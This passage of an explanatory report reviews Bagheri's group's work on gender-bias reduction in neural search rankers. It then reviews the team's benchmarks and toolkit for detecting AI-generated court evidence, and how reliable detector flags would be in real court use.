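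Bagheri's group repeatedly described AdvBert as reducing bias but making retrieval less effective. In their comparisons on the 215 queries, its MRR was often 20% or more below that of the original ranker. But Rekabsaz and colleagues had saved up to 160 versions of each model, and only the fairest ones lost that much (21% for BERT-Tiny and 26% for BERT-Mini). When they chose versions by a combined score for fairness and effectiveness, NFaiRR for BERT-Mini still rose from 0.854 to 0.900, while MRR fell from 0.216 to 0.215. They reported significant gains in fairness without a significant loss of effectiveness, as Bagheri's group later did.

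The similar losses suggest that Bagheri's group compared its own moderate settings with AdvBert's most extreme ones. Even in the comparisons the group published, AdvBert sometimes did better. In the negative sampling study, AdvBert cut ARaB for BERT-Mini by 73%, compared with 52% for the group's method, but it also lowered MRR by 26%, compared with 3%.

The group's later method is closer to AdvBert. Seyedsalehi, Salamat and colleagues (2025), in *Gender disentangled representation learning in neural rankers*, split a ranker's internal numbers into two parts. One part learns to predict gender and the other learns relevance, and only the relevance part ranks passages. They also retested several older methods under the same conditions. These are the top-ten results for MiniLM on the 1,765 neutral queries:

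| Training method | MRR | NFaiRR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.267 | 0.707 |
| Penalty in the loss function | 0.281 | 0.740 |
| Separate gender part | 0.297 | 0.762 |
| Gendered negative samples | 0.274 | 0.881 |
| Gendered negative samples and separate gender part | 0.239 | 0.915 |
| AdvBert | 0.008 | 0.966 |

Seyedsalehi and colleagues emphasise the new method, which has the highest MRR. The older, much simpler approach of choosing gendered negative samples looks at least as good, since it improved NFaiRR far more and did not lower MRR. The new method also did badly with BERT-Mini, where MRR on the same queries fell by 22% while NFaiRR rose by only 4%. The split is also incomplete, since the relevance part still had about three-quarters of the original association in a test of whether MiniLM links men with science and women with the arts.

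AdvBert's MRR of 0.008 means it almost never found the right passage. The team says AdvBert's developers confirmed the very low values. However, the paper gives the same MRR, ARaB and NFaiRR figures, apart from rounding, for AdvBert on BERT-Mini. Two different models are unlikely to match this closely, so this may be a copying error. It seems safer to judge AdvBert by its original results.

### Does less bias mean worse search?

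Bagheri's group mostly argues that its methods are free because the drop in effectiveness is not statistically significant. This only means that the test couldn't rule out chance. How large a drop can go unnoticed depends on the number of queries n and on the standard deviation σ of the change from query to query. An average drop is significant at the usual level if it exceeds roughly:

1.96 × σ / √n

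If σ is 0.3, MRR on the 215 queries would have to fall by more than 0.04 for the drop to be statistically significant. That is a fifth of the 0.2 or so that many of these rankers score on that set. Bigdeli and colleagues report that AdvBert did not significantly reduce BERT-Tiny's MRR, although MRR fell from 0.175 to 0.136, or 22%. Rekabsaz and colleagues had found a slightly smaller percentage drop on the same queries to be significant.

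With 1,765 queries, the threshold would be only 0.014. The drops in the negative sampling study were 0.023 to 0.025 on that set, so it is surprising that Bigdeli and colleagues describe them as not significant. That would require the changes to vary much more between queries than this example assumes.

The way the group chose its settings makes the problem worse. For both the negative samples and the artificial judgements, the group increased the amount until the drop became significant, then went back one step. This tends to select the largest drop that the test can't detect. A better approach is to decide in advance how large a drop would matter and test whether the actual drop is smaller, as Bagheri's group did for changes in review scores in its 2026 work on LLM judges.

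Fairness scores also need to be checked against effectiveness, because a poor ranker can score well on fairness. Rekabsaz and colleagues calculated that passages picked at random from MS MARCO would score 0.971 on NFaiRR for the 215 queries, higher than any ranker they tested. Most text doesn't mention gender, so a system can become more neutral by returning less relevant passages.

A good argument in the group's favour is that some of the measured drop in MRR could come from sparse labelling. MS MARCO usually has one labelled answer per query, so a neutral passage that answers the query equally well often has no label. If a ranker moves that passage above the labelled one, MRR falls but the user loses nothing. The cases where MRR rose also show that a trade-off between reducing bias and ranking well isn't inevitable.

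Still, a small loss of effectiveness seems the more likely outcome for most rankers, and researchers outside the group continue to find one. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025) tested a ranker with an adjustable weight for controlling gender bias, and stronger control slightly reduced its effectiveness. Chen and colleagues also say that the earlier methods sometimes take substantial resources to run or reduce performance. Settling how much users lose would require asking people whether the passages that debiased rankers move to the top answer the query.

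## How tools for spotting AI-made court evidence are built and tested

Since November 2025, Bagheri has applied the methods of his search research to evidence that someone may have made or altered with AI. As in that research, he builds test collections and measures where systems fail, in this case at telling real exhibits from fake ones. He and Maura Grossman co-direct the network Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content, which has $700,000 over two years from the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, according to *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025).

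### The planned tool

The network has promised a free, open-source tool to help courts spot suspicious material. Judges, court staff and people who appear without a lawyer could use it. The stated aim in CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content* is to "support — not supplant — human judgment".

Bagheri has said little in public about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video and audio made with AI. His one remark in the launch announcement is about how easy forgery has become: "The issue now is that you can do this at scale and at convenience." Brooks explains that forging evidence used to take a lot of time and money.

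Grossman, who speaks for the project more often, has made more detailed promises. In paNOW's *Real or fake* (2025), a Canadian Press story, she said that the tool must give courts a confidence level and the reasons for it. She expects a "minimum viable product" within the two years and is already considering later funding, because detectors need constant work as AI generators improve. A typical target is someone in family court who made a fake video with a phone and a free program. She doesn't expect to stop sophisticated criminals.

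By March 2026 the team was pairing real documents and images with closely matched fakes to train models to tell them apart, Grossman told Wilbur (2026) in *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*. She also planned contests in which outsiders would try to get forgeries past the tool. The team has since published test data and research software.

### Two kinds of mistake

*Deepfakes in Court* (2024), a law review article that Grossman co-wrote, warns judges that a court can accept fake evidence as real or dismiss real evidence as fake.

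A California court rejected an AI-generated video presented as footage of a real witness, and penalised the people who submitted it. In Canada, Presser said in the Law Times article *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* that fabricated evidence, including AI-generated text messages full of threats, is becoming a serious problem in family cases.

The second mistake becomes more likely as forgery gets easier, because claims that a genuine recording is fake become more plausible. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the advantage this gives liars the "liar's dividend" in 2018, according to National Magazine. Two defendants in trials over the January 6 riot at the US Capitol tried to use it by claiming that AI could have made the video showing them there.

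Courts have so far asked for more than a bare possibility that evidence is fake. In *Huang v. Tesla*, a California court rejected a vague suggestion that a video might be a deepfake, according to Thomson Reuters. In the Canadian case *R v Medow*, a man accused of assaulting a police officer suggested that footage from the officer's body camera and squad car was altered, or even a deepfake, as part of a police conspiracy to frame him, according to the Canadian Technology Law Association. The judge accepted that deepfakes exist but declined to infer tampering, as Merminod, Dingle and Nickerson report in *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* (2026).

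A detector has to guard against both missing fakes and wrongly flagging genuine evidence. Flagging more items tends to reduce the first mistake but increase the second. A wrong flag casts doubt on genuine evidence, and would give someone like the accused in *Medow* a much better argument than a vague suspicion would.

### Documents and a toolkit

In June 2026 the team released *The CIFAR Synthetic Evidence Corpus for Detecting AI-Generated Evidence*. It covers documents such as receipts and administrative records, according to PulseAugur's *New datasets tackle AI-generated evidence in legal settings*. Many ordinary disputes depend on such documents, which are easy to overlook next to deepfake videos.

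The same month, *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) introduced a toolkit that lets researchers run 61 existing detectors on 22 datasets with the same few commands. Researchers usually publish each detector with its own test data, image preparation and scoring, which makes the reported results hard to compare. Bagheri and Grossman are among the toolkit's developers.

Thirty-six of the 61 detectors are for text. Many of these use a separate language model to measure how predictable each word is, since AI-generated text tends to contain more predictable words. The 15 image detectors look for traces of the generation process, such as unusual patterns in fine detail, or compare an image with a reconstructed copy. The ten audio detectors look for small irregularities in the sound or use models already trained on large amounts of speech.

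Ebrahimi and colleagues found that text detectors do fairly well when AI writes a passage from scratch, but detectors that rely on word statistics do little better than guessing when AI only rewrites or polishes a person's text. Even a correct flag might mislead a judge, because someone who used AI to tidy up a truthful statement hasn't fabricated anything.

The toolkit doesn't cover video, although all the alleged deepfakes described above involved video. Ebrahimi and colleagues plan to add it. They also warn against fully automated use of the toolkit where the stakes are high.

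### The image benchmark

The team's most detailed results come from its test of photographs. *A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence*, a paper for a November 2026 conference, presents a set of 720 genuine images and 785 altered or invented ones. McConvey and Ebrahimi wrote it with colleagues, again including Bagheri and Grossman. The images are surveillance frames, dashcam stills and consumer photos, three kinds that courts often see.

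The fakes come in three tiers:

- **Scene conditions (349 images):** the edit changes the weather, lighting, time of day or size of a crowd.
- **A single element (301 images):** the edit adds, removes or changes something important, such as a person, a traffic light's colour or visible damage.
- **Complete fabrication (135 images):** a model invents the whole picture from a written prompt.

Older test collections mostly contain swapped faces, wholly synthetic pictures or conventionally edited photos. In a court case, a small change can matter more. Turning a traffic light from red to green leaves most of the photo looking the same, but the photo now supports the other driver's account.

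To imitate an ordinary person using a consumer tool, McConvey and colleagues wrote 27 prompt templates, typically with an instruction to make one change and leave the rest alone. They used these with OpenAI's GPT Image 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 and Adobe's Firefly 5 to produce most of the fakes. For a smaller set, people refined images over several rounds in Photoshop and ChatGPT, as a more determined forger might.

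The team then ran four detectors from DetectZoo on all 1,505 images. A detector scores each image and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The team used the detectors as released, without retraining them on this kind of image or adjusting their thresholds.

One of the measures, ROC-AUC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine image. Suppose two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine images score 0.6 and 0.2. The fake scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one fake and one genuine image, so ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would get 1.

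| Detector | ROC-AUC | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 0.674 | 46.9% | 22.4% |
| UnivFD | 0.643 | 33.6% | 16.8% |
| CNNSpot | 0.639 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| DRCT | 0.621 | 23.8% | 14.1% |

Even the best detector, D3, missed more than half of the fakes and wrongly flagged over a fifth of the genuine images. McConvey and colleagues describe the other three as near chance, which is a little harsh, since they score only slightly below D3. CNNSpot flagged only about four images, half of them genuine. But its ROC-AUC is similar to the others', so its scores contain some information, and the problem is that its threshold is far too strict for these images.

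A better threshold would help CNNSpot, but lowering any detector's threshold catches more fakes and also flags more genuine images. To catch more fakes while flagging fewer genuine images, researchers would need scores that separate the two more clearly, which they might get by retraining the detectors on similar edits.

D3's results also varied by type of image. Its ROC-AUC was 0.78 on consumer photos and 0.69 on surveillance frames but only 0.55 on dashcam stills, barely better than guessing. It caught between 46% and 71% of fakes, depending on which model had made them. It gave very low scores to fakes that people had refined by hand in Photoshop and caught none of them.

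These results probably understate what existing detectors can do. In DetectZoo's own tests, five image detectors (FatFormer, AIDE, SAFE, Co-SPY and C2P-CLIP) worked best on unfamiliar generators, and McConvey and colleagues tested none of them. CNNSpot dates from 2020 and was trained on images from a single early generator. The five stronger detectors might also fail on small edits, since their good results come from older collections, but the benchmark can't show whether they would.

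McConvey and colleagues also conclude that detectors struggle with local edits in particular. That is plausible, but they report D3's results by image family and generator, not by tier, so readers can't tell whether D3 missed changed traffic lights more often than completely invented scenes.

### How much a flag means

More than half of the benchmark's images are fake, so about 70% of D3's flags were correct. In a court where most exhibits are genuine, far fewer would be. If p is the share of exhibits that are fake, r is the share of fakes the detector catches (its recall) and f is the share of genuine items it wrongly flags (its false positive rate), then:

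share of flags that are correct = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

If 50 of 1,000 exhibits were fake, D3 would flag about 23 of them, along with about 213 of the 950 genuine ones. Only 23 of the 236 flags would be correct. A flag would therefore raise the chance that an exhibit is fake from 5% to about 10%, and the absence of a flag would lower it to about 3.5%, so neither result should change a judge's mind much.

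The 5% is only an assumption, and courts would probably use a detector mainly on disputed exhibits. If half of those were fake, about two-thirds of D3's flags would be correct. That is much more useful, but the other third would still cast doubt on real evidence.

According to an unattributed quotation in the launch announcement, even a tool that gets "50, 60 or 70 percent of the way" would help courts a great deal. This could be true of a tool that rarely flags genuine items. But at D3's false positive rate, a tool that caught 70% of the fakes in the first example would produce about six wrong flags for every correct one.

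### How people and general AI models compare

A separate study from the Université de Montréal, *Can You Trust What You See* (2026), tested whether people or general-purpose AI models do better at spotting fakes. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef collected 200 real photos of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. They had GPT-4o describe each photo and gave the description to six image generators, which produced 1,200 fakes. Then 136 people without forensic training each judged ten real and ten fake images.

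The participants were right 64.8% of the time when they gave a definite answer. They rejected 36% of real photos and accepted 35% of fakes. On images from the two strongest generators, they did no better than guessing. Receipts caused the most false alarms. Participants rejected 51% of the real ones, often because of creases or warping that are normal on thermal paper. This suggests the CIFAR team was right to collect documents as well as photos.

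Tan and colleagues gave the same images to four AI models that can interpret pictures, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of them flagged a real photo as fake. On average they caught 44% of the fakes, close to D3's recall on the CIFAR images. In the example with 1,000 exhibits, they would flag about 22 fakes and no real exhibits.

But 200 real photos are too few to show that false alarms never happen. A model that wrongly flags 1.5% of real photos would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them, and would wrongly flag about 14 of the 950 genuine exhibits. That would still be far better than D3. However, the two studies used different images, and Tan and colleagues tested only complete fabrications, not edits to real photos.

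Although the models averaged 44%, they caught 98% of the fakes from one generator and only 6% of those from Gemini 3 Pro Image, so a forger could avoid detection by choosing a better generator. Using all four models together wouldn't help much, because all four missed the same 39% of the fakes. The models were also most often wrong when they reported the highest confidence, so the confidence score Grossman plans to show users could mislead them. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but image generators have improved too.

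Tan and colleagues also tested three specialised detectors, which did worse than the general models. One of them, UnivFD, caught none of the 1,200 fakes, although it caught 34% in the CIFAR benchmark. A detector's performance can evidently vary greatly between sets of images, so a court can't assume that a published error rate applies to the exhibit in front of it.

People and models often made different mistakes, and Tan and colleagues recommend combining human judgment, models and records of where a file came from. On 15% of the images, however, most people and most models were wrong. The participants knew that some images were fake, and they saw each one without the testimony or case file that a real court would have.

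### Whether courts should rely on a detector

Courts have never treated a photo as proof by itself. Someone usually has to explain where it came from, and the other side can question that person and offer evidence that contradicts the photo. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in 2020 that these methods are enough to deal with deepfakes, and she still holds that view, according to Starling Lab (2026). Grossman wants stronger rules. She and Paul Grimm, a retired US judge, proposed an addition to the federal rules of evidence, and an advisory committee considered it in November 2024, according to NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025).

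Pfefferkorn's argument seems strongest for cases like *Medow*, where two cameras recorded the same encounter and the officer could testify about it. It seems weaker in a custody dispute where one parent says the other's recording is fake. Neither parent may be able to pay an expert, and there aren't enough forensic analysts to check every suspected fake, according to Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025). British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal bars parties from filing evidence that AI created or altered, according to Law360 Canada, but such a ban is hard to enforce if nobody can check whether AI was used.

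Provenance records are an alternative to detectors. A camera or image generator can attach a cryptographic record to a file or hide a watermark in the picture, so others can check where it came from. But many devices and generators don't do this, and Tan and colleagues note that running an image through a second AI model can remove a watermark. Grossman told Wilbur that forgers can also add AI watermarks to genuine files to discredit them. A missing or suspicious record therefore doesn't prove much.

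The main argument against relying on a detector is that its numerical score can look more authoritative than it is. The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) issued guidelines on judges' use of AI, partly to keep judges from delegating their decisions to it. A judge who excluded a photo only because software had flagged it would come close to delegating the decision. A judge could also make the opposite mistake and accept a fake as genuine because the software had not flagged it.

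Forgers could also test a fake against an open-source detector and keep adjusting the fake until it passes. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge this risk for DetectZoo, but argue that secrecy is a poor defence and that open testing does more good than harm. When a detector is used in court, openness lets an accused person's lawyer examine how it works.

Grossman has criticised commercial detectors for bias against people who aren't native English speakers. McConvey and colleagues don't report whether the detectors they tested wrongly flag images of some groups more often, which is surprising given Bagheri's earlier research on bias.

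A tool is still worth building, provided that courts treat its flags as a reason to investigate. A judge could respond to a flag by asking for the original file and questioning whoever took the photo, which would do little harm if the flag were wrong. The tool would also need to come with error rates for each type of exhibit, because a single average for D3 would hide that it was barely better than guessing on dashcam images.
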